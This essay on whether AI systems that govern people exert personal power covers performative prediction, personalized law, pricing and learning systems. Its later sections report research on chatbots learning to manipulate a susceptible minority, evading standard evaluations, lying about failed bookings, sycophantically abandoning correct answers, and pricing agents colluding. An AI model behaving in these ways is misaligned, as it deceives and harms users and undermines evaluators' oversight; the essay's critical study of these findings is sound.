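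Even then, a forecast that is right about the valley can be wrong about individual households. Suppose 40 of every 100 households would over-use water, and the system names 40, of which 24 actually would. The total is correct, which is all the engineers need to plan the reservoir. But 16 of the named households would have saved water, and the system misses 16 that would have over-used it.

Errors of this sort don't make a ruler's power more impersonal. An employer who wrongly suspects a worker of disloyalty can still dismiss her, so she is as subject to his will as if he had been right.

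### Forecasts that change what they forecast

When an authority acts on a forecast, the forecast's accuracy becomes harder to interpret. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of water use may change the outcome if the authority acts on it.

Say that the authority forecasts the share of households that will over-use water next month, and sends out inspectors in proportion. If $p$ is the predicted share, the actual share is

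$$a = 0.6 - 0.5p.$$

Without a forecast, the authority sends no inspectors, and 60% of households over-use. Its first forecast is based on data from before the inspections, so it is 60%. The authority then retrains the model every month on the latest data, so the actual share of households that over-use each month becomes the next month's forecast.

| Month | Forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
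| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.4125 |
| Eventually | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first forecast prompts so many inspections that over-use falls to half of what the model predicted. The next forecast is too low, so inspections drop and over-use rises again. Each forecast misses 0.4 by half as much as the one before, and the forecasts settle there because a forecast of 0.4 produces over-use of $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$.

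Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like this performatively stable. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of outcomes that follows when the authority uses a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the error, retraining chooses

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if this step returns the same model. Its predictions are then correct for the world that its own use produces. Without the forecast the share would be 0.6, but an auditor who compared the final forecast with the meters would find no error, and might conclude that the authority had merely discovered how the valley behaves.

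Retraining does not always converge. If households reacted twice as strongly, so that $a = 0.6 - p$, the forecast would alternate between 0.6 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges, and *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) surveys extensions to cases such as several predictors retraining at once. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a suitably restrained form of retraining can converge on the direction of a stable signal in the data even when the model's influence is very strong. In the valley, moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest figure would take it from 0.6 to 0.3, where it would stay.

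A stable forecast is also not always the most accurate one available. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out the difference: the best model minimises error while taking into account how its own use changes the outcomes, whereas retraining treats the latest outcomes as given. To see this in the original example, count each household as 1 if it over-uses and 0 if it doesn't, and give every household the forecast $p$. The average squared error is

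$$a(1-a) + (a-p)^2.$$

This error is 0.24 at the stable forecast of 0.4. If the authority forecast 0.425 instead, over-use would fall to 0.3875 and the error to 0.23875. The forecast would be slightly too high, but the extra inspections would make the households more alike and so easier to predict.

The gain is tiny, and monthly retraining would never find it, but a system that tried different forecasts and kept whichever had the lowest error could. The system would then be changing people's behavior to predict them better, even though its objective was only accuracy.

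### The argument from anticipation

Someone might argue that being modelled already means being subject to a will. Gravity doesn't act on a climber because he is going to slip, but a system that forecasts a person's choice can respond to it before she makes it. On this argument, the system must treat her as someone who chooses, and only something like a will could do that.

Predicting something doesn't by itself give the predictor power over it. A tide table predicts the sea without moving it. A timetable of a neighbour's dog walks might be intrusive, but he could still walk the dog whenever he liked. In Hume's example, a prisoner led to the scaffold foresees what his guards will do but has no power over them.

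The argument is stronger when a forecast triggers action. If the authority expects a household to overuse water on Tuesday, a reminder on Monday still leaves the household free to decide, but closing the valve on Monday removes the choice. A fine on Wednesday would also pressure the household, but it would apply only if the household had actually overused water.

Closing the valve also removes the evidence that the forecast was wrong. If the authority cuts off all 40 households that the system names, all 40 will use little water, including the 16 that would have saved water anyway. Those 16 can't show what they would have done, and the authority will have no record of a named household that it left alone.

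A representation can still be accurate without any regard for the person. The model that estimates 500 litres for a family doesn't need to represent the family as choosing anything, and could forecast rainfall in the same way. An automatic brake may predict a pedestrian's path and stop the car before she steps out, but nobody would say that she was subject to the brake's will. The argument from anticipation therefore fails, because a system can predict someone's choice without treating them as a chooser.

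This reply shows that a system can model people without having a will, but it doesn't show that the constraint is impersonal, because a system can take account of someone without caring about her. A landlord who studies each tenant to work out the highest rent she will pay may not care about her, yet her rent depends on his will. Unlike the brake, he uses what he knows about her to get something from her.

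Whether a forecast subjects someone to a will therefore depends largely on what the forecast is for. In the water authority's frozen model, engineers decided how an estimate becomes a limit, so any will behind the limit is theirs. It is harder to say whose will is involved when the system itself works out what to do with the forecast.

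## Treating each person differently

According to an old argument, rules are impersonal because their makers do not know whom the rules will affect. A ruler with forecasts about individuals can know quite well whom a rule will affect and how, which weakens this argument.

### The lawgiver's ignorance

Rousseau makes one version of the argument in *The Social Contract*, published the same year as *Emile*. In the chapter *Law*, he says that law considers "subjects en masse and actions in the abstract", never a particular person or action. A law may therefore create privileges, or set up classes of citizens and state the qualifications for each, but it can't name the people who receive the privileges or belong to the classes. If the sovereign (the people acting together as lawmaker) gives an order about a particular matter, Rousseau calls it a decree, which is an act of government and not a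 law.

Rousseau argues that a will directed at one member splits the people into that member and everyone else, and the others are not the whole people. When the whole people decides for the whole people, each subject is also an author of the law. So for him a general law does express a will, but one that the subject shares.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1960) went further in *The Constitution of Liberty*, arguing that someone who obeys a general law is not subject to another person's will at all. A man knows that a bonfire on his living-room floor will burn his house down, and that setting fire to his neighbour's house will put him in jail. Hayek sees little difference between the two kinds of knowledge, because the man can use either to make his plans.

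Hayek thinks a law can be impersonal even when it is applied to a particular person, because choice is separated from knowledge. The lawgiver chooses the rule without knowing the cases, and the judge who knows the case has no choice about what follows from the rule. Jury service counts as impersonal for a similar reason. Nobody can foresee or avoid it, but jurors are picked by lot, so Hayek compares being called to an "act of God".

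Neither writer demands identical treatment. Hayek accepts special rules for the blind, or for people above a certain age, if most people inside the group and most people outside it favour the distinction. He calls the distinction privilege if only the insiders favour it and discrimination if only the outsiders do.

Prediction creates a problem for both accounts. Before adopting a formula for water limits, an authority could run it on every household's records and list the limit each would receive. The formula would name nobody, as Rousseau requires, but the officials would know exactly whom it would hurt and could adjust it until it produced the limits they wanted.

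Hayek's test for fair distinctions also stops working as the groups shrink, because it relies on a majority inside the group, and a group of one has no majority. Ten yes-or-no facts about each household give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible profiles. In a valley of 1,000 households, if the facts were independent and evenly split, about 38% of households would have a profile that no other household shared.

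Some of Hayek's separation can still survive if engineers choose a function without looking at how it affects any particular person, and then freeze it. The machine reads each household's records but can't depart from the function, just as Hayek's judge can't depart from the law. The separation breaks down when the same system both has information about a person and chooses how to treat her.

### A law for each person

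Some legal scholars would welcome a lawgiver that knew each person's circumstances. Casey and Niblett's *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) starts from a trade-off between two kinds of law. A rule such as "55 miles per hour" is clear but ignores circumstances, while a standard such as "drive reasonably" can fit every case but may leave drivers unsure what it required of them until a judge decides. A micro-directive would combine the advantages of both. The legislature would enact a goal, machines would translate it into a vast number of simple commands, and each citizen would receive the command for her situation when she needed it. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives the copyright takedown notice as an example already in use.

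Lawmakers would have to be much more explicit about their goals. In a later essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, Casey and Niblett point out that an algorithm designed only to minimise accidents would set the speed limit at zero. Someone has to decide how much weight to give accidents, travel time, pollution and fuel. A legislature that sets one limit for everybody makes the same judgement without having to state it.

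The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat extend the idea to much of the law in their book *Personalized Law* (2021). University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022) describes proposals of theirs such as speed limits that appear on each driver's dashboard. A novice driving through an unfamiliar city in the rain would have to go slower than an experienced driver on a familiar road in sunshine. Ben-Shahar says that if such schemes cut the 40,000 annual road deaths by 30%, they would save 12,000 lives a year, though the 30% is hypothetical. Finland already scales traffic fines to the offender's income.

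In *What Is Personalized Law?*, Ben-Shahar (2022) argues that personalized law is compatible with equality. It would apply the same principles to the facts of each person, treating each as "a pool of one". He thinks it is unjust to treat people uniformly when they differ in relevant ways. He accepts some limits, such as that personalization suits constitutional rights poorly because they are much more valuable to society than to the individual holder.

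On this defence, what makes the law general is its aim, since the commands differ from person to person. Hayek would not accept that. A concrete result to be achieved "can never be a law", he writes, and he compares rules with the orders that the head of a household gives his servants. The servants may work out the details for themselves, but they still serve his ends. A micro-directive can leave people even less room, because it may tell them exactly what to do. (A water limit is milder, since the family decides how to use its litres.)

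Rousseau could probably accept more of the scheme. The goal might count as a law if the whole people enacted it, and each personal command would then be a decree. But that would make the AI ruler a magistrate, an official who deals with people one at a time, and people usually find an official's commands harder to bear than impersonal constraints such as the weather.

### Gravity and the water formula

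Anyone who thinks that different treatment makes a ruler's power personal has to explain why gravity is different. Near the ground, a body of mass $m$ has weight

$$W = mg,$$

where $g$ is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A boulder therefore presses down much harder than a pebble, but nobody thinks that gravity has singled it out.

An authority's formula can look much the same. Let $u$ be a household's average daily use last month in litres and $n$ the number of residents, and let the daily limit be

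$$L = 30 + 0.25u + 30n.$$

A couple and a man living alone each used 120 litres of water a day. The same formula set the couple's limit at 30 + 30 + 60 = 120 litres and the man's at 30 + 30 + 30 = 90.

The comparison shows that treating people differently isn't enough to make a constraint personal. But applying one function to everyone doesn't make it impersonal either, because any way of treating people can meet that condition. A tyrant who allows his friends 120 litres and his enemies 90 is applying one function to everybody, with the person's name as its input. He could even leave out the names, because enough other facts about each household would pick out the same people. Nobody can be favoured in this way under gravity, because any two bodies of equal mass weigh the same in the same place.

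Endicott, in *Law is Impersonal*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Porat, tries to say when law stops being general. In one of their examples, a driver gets a $97 parking fine while a poorer friend paid $39. Endicott says that if the city multiplies a basic fine by 2.5 for people in the upper income band, the same general rule applies to both drivers, and it may well be a better rule than a flat fine. He contrasts this with a tax office that uses an algorithm to calculate what each person can afford from her spending. This would prevent bribery, but he still calls the result arbitrary because the only basis for the bill would be "the unregulated say-so of the machine".

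The water formula differs from gravity in at least three ways: someone chose its inputs, it serves an aim, and the people subject to it may be unable to check it.

The choice of inputs is the least important of these. An official decided that a water limit should depend on the number of residents, whereas nobody decided that weight should depend on mass. But people chose the inputs of every human law, including the law against arson. If that made a constraint personal, no law could come close to the necessity of nature, as Rousseau hoped some might. The argument also fails for large language models, since nobody chooses their features. The choice does make officials responsible for the formula in a way that nobody is responsible for gravity. If they leave out medical need and a patient on home dialysis runs short of water, the officials are to blame.

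The aim matters more. Suppose the authority replaces the number of residents with a prediction, so that the limit becomes

$$L = 60 + 0.25u + 30c,$$

where $c$ is 1 if a model expects the household to complain about a low limit and 0 if it doesn't. The model expects the couple to complain and the man to keep quiet. Their limits are 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 and 60 + 30 + 0 = 90, exactly as before. But the first formula gives more water to households with more people to wash and feed, while the second gives more to households that might cause trouble. Under the second, the man gets less because he will put up with it.

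Every law has some aim, so having one can't be what makes a constraint personal. Hayek suggests a narrower distinction. He thinks a rule's usefulness has to justify the rule as a whole, but not each application of it. An allowance of 30 litres per resident fits this description, because the authority applies it even to a resident who hardly ever washes. A system doesn't fit it if it calculates, for each household, the limit that would best serve the authority's purpose. Like the landlord who studies his tenants before setting their rents, such a system uses what it knows about each household to get something from that household. This is the biggest of the three differences between an AI ruler and gravity, and it applies most strongly to micro-directives.

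People's inability to check the formula is harder to assess. People lived with gravity for thousands of years without knowing its equation, so ignorance of how a constraint works doesn't make it personal. But anyone could drop a stone, and what they learned held for everyone else's stones too. The man with a limit of 90 litres sees only that number, and can't find out what it would be if the model predicted he was more likely to complain. Comparing his limit with the couple's wouldn't tell him which formula is being used, because their limits fit both.

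Hayek would consider this a serious fault, because he says the law's demands on a person must depend only on circumstances she can be presumed to know or be able to find out. A household cannot look up its own predicted temper. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment on Ben-Shahar and Porat's book, adds that uniform rules make injustice easier to detect. If every household had the same unfair limit, a thousand neighbours would share the man's grievance.

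His ignorance means he can't rule out a will behind his limit, though it doesn't prove there is one. On Pettit's account of domination, it also gives the officials power over him. If they could switch from the first formula to the second without anyone noticing, they would have unchecked power over the households whichever formula they were using.

### Personal prices and personal pay

Companies have more experience with personalized treatment than governments do, and their prices show what it changes. Hayek observes that in everyday trade we are "only impersonal means to our fellows". A baker doesn't care what a customer does with the bread, and she can buy from someone else if he tries to exploit her. In a market with many sellers, a buyer takes the price as given, as a farmer takes the weather. People's choices determine the price, but nobody sets it with her in mind.

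A price set for one buyer is different. If a seller with no competitors pays £3 to supply each ticket, and three buyers would pay at most £10, £7 and £4, the most profitable single price is £7.

| | Single price | A price for each buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer willing to pay £10 | Pays £7 | Pays £10 |
| Buyer willing to pay £7 | Pays £7 | Pays £7 |
| Buyer willing to pay £4 | Does not buy | Pays £4 |
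| Seller's profit | £8 | £12 |
| Buyers' total gain | £3 | £0 |

Personal prices help the third buyer, who can now get a ticket. But the first buyer pays £3 more just because the seller knows she is willing to. That gives her a reason to pretend to be poorer or less keen than she is, which she did not have when the price was £7 for everyone. Rousseau thought that dependence on a master taught people this kind of pretence.

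The best evidence on pay comes from a study of Uber, which introduced dynamic pricing in the UK in 2023, using software to set fares and drivers' pay in real time. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers access their data, to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after the change, and on some trips it took more than half, according to passages quoted in Global Payroll Association's *Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm*. Binns says in University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* that Uber's cut was larger on more expensive trips.

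Workplace Journal's *Uber drivers face more unpaid hours under dynamic pay system, study reveals* (2025) reports that gross hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06. The study concludes that hourly pay is stagnant and lower in real terms, so much of that fall presumably reflects inflation. Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

Even taken at face value, these figures don't show that Uber personalizes pay. Uber's share could vary with the route, time and demand rather than with the driver. When dynamic pricing arrived, unions feared that it would target drivers according to their willingness to accept lower fares. To test that, researchers would need to compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment. The 258 drivers had also chosen to request their own data, so they may not be typical.

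The study shows how hard it is for a driver to check a pay formula alone. Each driver knows only their own trips, so the pattern appeared only when hundreds of them pooled their records. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that pools drivers' records for labour organisers. It collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, and fees averaged $7.44 of a $24.71 charge, or 30%. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, says that dynamic pay leaves workers' incomes to processes they "cannot see, influence or meaningfully challenge".

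Shoppers are even less likely to pool their records. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published initial findings on "surveillance pricing", based on documents from companies that supply pricing tools to at least 250 businesses. The tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements. But the staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical examples, so the findings are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often two people pay different prices for the same thing.

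Much of the legal response has relied on disclosure. Since 2022, EU law has required online traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025. A buyer learns from such a notice that her price was personalized, but not what anyone else paid or which facts about her affected it. Platform workers in the EU should soon learn somewhat more. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to implement the Platform Work Directive, which entitles these workers to information about the automated systems that affect their pay.

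### Personalized persuasion

Personalization may have much less effect when a system tries to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to a participant's personal details shifted opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by as much as 51%.

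Other evidence points to a larger effect. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. The model had a statistically significant advantage over human debaters only when it received its opponent's demographic details. Neither experiment shows what a ruler could do with years of records on each person, and an authority that controls the valves can reduce water use without persuading anyone.

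If the larger study is right, a ruler that wanted to sway its people might do best to use one technique that worked on nearly everyone. It would act on them all alike, as gravity does, while still trying to get something from each of them.

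## Adjusting to people over time

A fixed formula can set a water limit for a single household, but an adaptive ruler also changes how it treats people as they respond to it. This can happen within one conversation or over months of retraining, and it can lead to threats and reprisals if the people adapt too.

### Pleading with a language model

Pleading can sway language models, although it cannot move Rousseau's natural constraints. The models are prone to sycophancy, which means they fit their answers to what a user believes or prefers rather than to what is true. They often withdraw a correct answer just because the user objects.

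A model that never changed its answer would be no better, since users are sometimes right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where a model under pressure changes a correct answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it changes a wrong answer to a correct one. Regressive sycophancy is the clearer sign that users can change a model's answer by insisting, even without a good reason.

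*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long language models resist a user who keeps arguing for a false belief. It used 100 questions that rest on a false assumption and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. Another language model played the user, who firmly believed the assumption or stereotype, never conceded, and made a new argument each turn. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model collapsed, meaning that it asserted the user's false belief as a general truth.

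| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | False assumption, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Between 2 and 8 percentage points of the false-assumption figures come from questions that the model got wrong at the start. The models resisted stereotypes better. Tang and her co-authors attribute this to safety training, which penalises a model for endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches it to stand by a fact.

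In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, the model called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but its answer left the correction out. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the cases where the model gave in, depending on the model and the type of question. Losing track of the right answer therefore does not explain most of these cases.

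Emotional appeals seemed to work best. They weakened the model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 21.6% for plain insistence and 20.0% for faulty logic. The simulated user picked its tactics as the conversation went along, so other differences between those turns may explain part of the gap.

Real users might give up long before the twenty-fifth turn, or argue less cleverly. When the researchers replaced the simulated user with prewritten objections, DeepSeek's model collapsed within five turns on 20% of the questions instead of 50%. A language model also did the scoring, although it agreed with a human on 88 of the 100 turns the researchers checked.

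Other tests give different figures, partly because they apply pressure differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average, but warns that each benchmark fixes its own wording and number of turns. Longer pressure isn't always more effective. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text, and in one of them, Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the rate of sycophancy in the model's reasoning fell from 37% under a single challenge to 11% under repeated ones.

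Developers can reduce sycophancy, but models' tendency to give in to objections seems harder to reduce. The training method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) made five models 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer the user had hinted at, but only 0 to 4 points less likely to give in to follow-up objections.

Rousseau's child gives up after five or six attempts to overcome a firm "No". With most of these models, a user who did the same would often be stopping too soon. If a benefits office let such a model decide claims, claimants would have good reason to keep arguing and to show distress, as they might with a human master. Pleading can therefore work on at least one common type of machine.

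This matters only if the model controls the decision. If it just explains a water limit set by a frozen formula, a household could get it to agree that the limit is unfair and still receive the same amount of water. A model's agreement may also be very weak evidence that a complaint is justified. *When the market asks no price* reports that language models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases on the ELEPHANT benchmark. Two neighbours who complained about each other to the same model might both be told that they were right.

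### Letters and fines

Version C of the water authority ignores words but adapts to meter readings. Suppose it can send a household either a letter or a fine, and the valley contains houses and flats. Each measure saves the following number of litres per household per day.

| | Letter | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| House | 12 | 8 |
| Flat | 2 | 15 |

The system doesn't have this table and must discover it by trial and error, a form of training called reinforcement learning. The score it receives after each action, here the number of litres saved, is its reward. For each combination of home and measure, the system keeps an estimate $Q$ of the reward. After each trial, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward $r$ that it actually received:

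$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. Let it be ½, and let every estimate start at 0.

Suppose the system first sends a letter to a flat. This saves 2 litres, so its estimate for letters to flats rises to 1. The estimate for fines is still 0, and a system that always chose the measure with the higher estimate would send letters to flats forever. Designers therefore make such systems try another measure now and then. The first time the system fines a flat, it saves 15 litres, and the estimate for fines rises to 7.5. From then on, it normally fines flats. For houses, the estimate for letters rises from 6 to 9 to 10.5 and then towards 12, while the estimate for fines never gets above 8, so houses keep getting letters.

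With 100 houses and 100 flats, sending everyone letters would save 1,400 litres a day, fining everyone would save 2,300, and the learned policy saves 2,700. Personalization benefits the houses, because an authority that cared only about savings and had to treat everyone alike would fine them too.

The engineers defined success as saving water, allowed the system to issue fines, and let it experiment, but no one chose to fine the flats. Perhaps fines work on the flats because people there have less money and are more afraid of losing it. If so, the system fines poorer households because fines hurt them more, although it has no record of anyone's income. An official who proposed this policy would probably have to defend it to colleagues, but version C can adopt it without anyone proposing it.

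Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has deployed a similar system. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes how it responds to accounts suspected of scraping, the automated copying of users' data. On Instagram, its measures include showing a warning, requiring a code sent by text message, making the user log in again and temporarily disabling the account. Models retrained daily predict how much scraping and how much ordinary activity each measure would prevent. The system picks the measure with the best predicted balance between the two, with some random variation so that it keeps learning. In a 14-day test on about 1.1 million Instagram accounts, it reduced scraping by 59% compared with fixed rules, without reducing activity. On Facebook, where the fixed rules were more sophisticated, the reduction was 4.5%.

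The system's choice of measures changed as people reacted to them. When engineers added a new warning that users had to acknowledge, the system initially chose it 13% of the time. A month later, after some scrapers had learned to get round the warning, the system chose it only 4% of the time. It made this change because the warning had become less effective, and it did not need to represent anyone as having outwitted it.

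The system also counts predicted bug reports as a negative, because a user who files one may be innocent. In principle, this favours people who complain, much like a water formula that gives more water to households likely to object. The effect was probably small, since the predictions of bug reports on Instagram were less accurate than a prediction of no reports would have been.

### Targeting the few who can be manipulated

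A chatbot can learn in the same way, from a user's thumbs-up instead of litres saved. This becomes dangerous when the user would approve of something harmful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the problem with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, a language model rated its answers as those users might, and further training favoured the highly rated answers. When all the users could be manipulated, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because they disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool.

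The researchers then made most users of a therapy chatbot rate harmful encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the 2% by cues in their background information, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot. This happened even when the researchers did not tell the chatbot that these users were gullible.

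The incentive is the same as in the example of letters and fines. Suppose the 98% rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and the 2% do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while giving each group what it rates highly gets 1. Training pushes towards the second approach even though the gain is only 0.04.

An inspector could easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none with a susceptible user. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and his co-authors suggest that such tests do not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

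The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training material. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking customers out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

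Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, showed similar increases in harmful behaviour. But the experiments involved no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that repeatedly deploying such chatbots on people would be expensive and ethically questionable. Independent replications are hard to find. The closest later evidence comes from chatbots that companies trained on real users' reactions, which had much milder side effects.

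### What real users' reactions taught chatbots

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts.

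The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, a rise from about 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. Its tone became more cheerful, and it started saying goodbye for no reason. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the training had taught the chatbot to end conversations.

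This is a real case of a system learning to get approval in a way its designers did not want, though saying goodbye too often is trivial compared with encouraging drug use. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but the published figures are averages over many users, so they cannot show whether the chatbot targeted a susceptible few.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by another company team, reports a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a chat, when flattery is common, so training directly on the ratings would encourage sycophancy. The team now uses predicted ratings only as an extra score when ranking possible answers. This weakens the incentive to flatter, but the ratings still influence which answers the team prefers.

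### How pricing programs learned to punish

In the examples so far, each action could be rewarded for its immediate result. A system that faces another adaptive system may do better if it also considers how the other will respond. Q-learning, an older method of reinforcement learning, does this by adding a term for the future to the rule for letters and fines:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

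Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, and $s'$ the situation that follows. The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action available next, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much that future value counts. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward matters.

Two shops sell the same product. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a week, and if both charge a low price, each earns 5. If only one charges a low price, it earns 16 and its rival earns 2. Undercutting therefore earns more in the current week, but if the rival responds with three weeks of low prices, the shop that undercut earns 16 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 31 over four weeks, when it could have earned 40 by keeping its price high. Policy regret measures this kind of loss. The rival can also gain immediately by punishing a price cut, because matching the low price earns it 5 a week and keeping its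 own price high earns it 2.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that Q-learning programs can discover such a strategy without being told to collude or punish. In simulated markets, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with cuts of their own.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. Q-learning programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. Language models can avoid the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially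 affected how high prices went. Concern about starting a price war partly explained these results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models divided up simulated markets in which firms choose how much of several goods to sell.

However, all of these programs acted as rival firms, which could answer each other's price cuts with their own. A ruler's subjects can't retaliate in kind; a household can't fine the water authority, for example. The programs also punished only each other, though their customers paid more. The experiments show that a system can learn to punish without being instructed to, but not how a ruler would use punishment.

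### An AI planner and its players

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), by Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind, studies a situation closer to a ruler's. It uses a game in which a planner repeatedly hands out money from a common pool to four players. Each player decides how much to return to the pool, and the returned money grows. If the players keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

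The planner's reward was the total the players kept over the whole game. It trained on neural networks that imitated how people had played earlier games. The researchers then tested it on 40 groups of real people over 40 rounds, tested three hand-written rules on 40 groups each, and compared how many games lasted until the end.

| How the planner shared out the money | Games that lasted all 40 rounds |
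|---|---|
| Equally | 5% |
| Half equally, half in proportion to what players had returned | 30% |
| In proportion to what players had returned | 60%, never with all four players still receiving money |
| By the learned policy | 65%, and in 55% of those all four players were still receiving money |

Equal shares let players keep everything and rely on the others to return something. Proportional shares could exclude someone for good, because a player who returned nothing received nothing and then had nothing to return. The learned planner often cut players off, but only briefly, and gave less when the pool was low. Players kept about 150% more in total under this planner than under the best hand-written rule.

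So the planner had learned to punish people and then forgive them, although its reward included neither. The results are encouraging because punishment served the people punished. But this depended on the planner being rewarded for the players' own income. A planner rewarded for whatever remained in the pool would have had reason to treat them quite differently. The players had also joined a short experiment with small stakes, and people under a real ruler would have much more to lose from being cut off.

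The researchers later wrote a simpler rule that imitated the planner's policy. It performed about as well, and players liked it better.

### When changing people pays

A system that takes the future into account can gain by changing the people it deals with. Version C sends letters to houses because a letter saves 12 litres a day and a fine saves 8. Suppose that three monthly fines would make a household so anxious about money that each later fine saved 15, as fines do in the flats. If we add up the daily savings for each month of a year, letters score 12 × 12 = 144 and fines score 3 × 8 + 9 × 15 = 159.

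The system keeps sending letters if its score covers only the current month, but a score covering the whole year gives it an incentive to make the household anxious through fines, which would start to improve that score in the eighth month. A drought can also make a family anxious, but the family's anxiety doesn't make the drought last longer.

So a system has an incentive to change people when its treatment of them affects their later behaviour and its objective rewards it for that behaviour. Whether it acts on the incentive depends on whether its training can discover the benefit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) discusses a recommender whose designers measure how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can improve by predicting users better, as intended, or by changing who uses it and how they behave. The paper calls changes that a system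 causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift", a concept related to performative prediction.

An incentive of this kind is hidden, in the paper's sense, if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. It can stay hidden for years and then start to affect the system's behavior when engineers change the learning algorithm or how they train the system. An authority that switched version C from monthly to yearly scores might bring out the incentive while thinking it was only encouraging the system to plan ahead.

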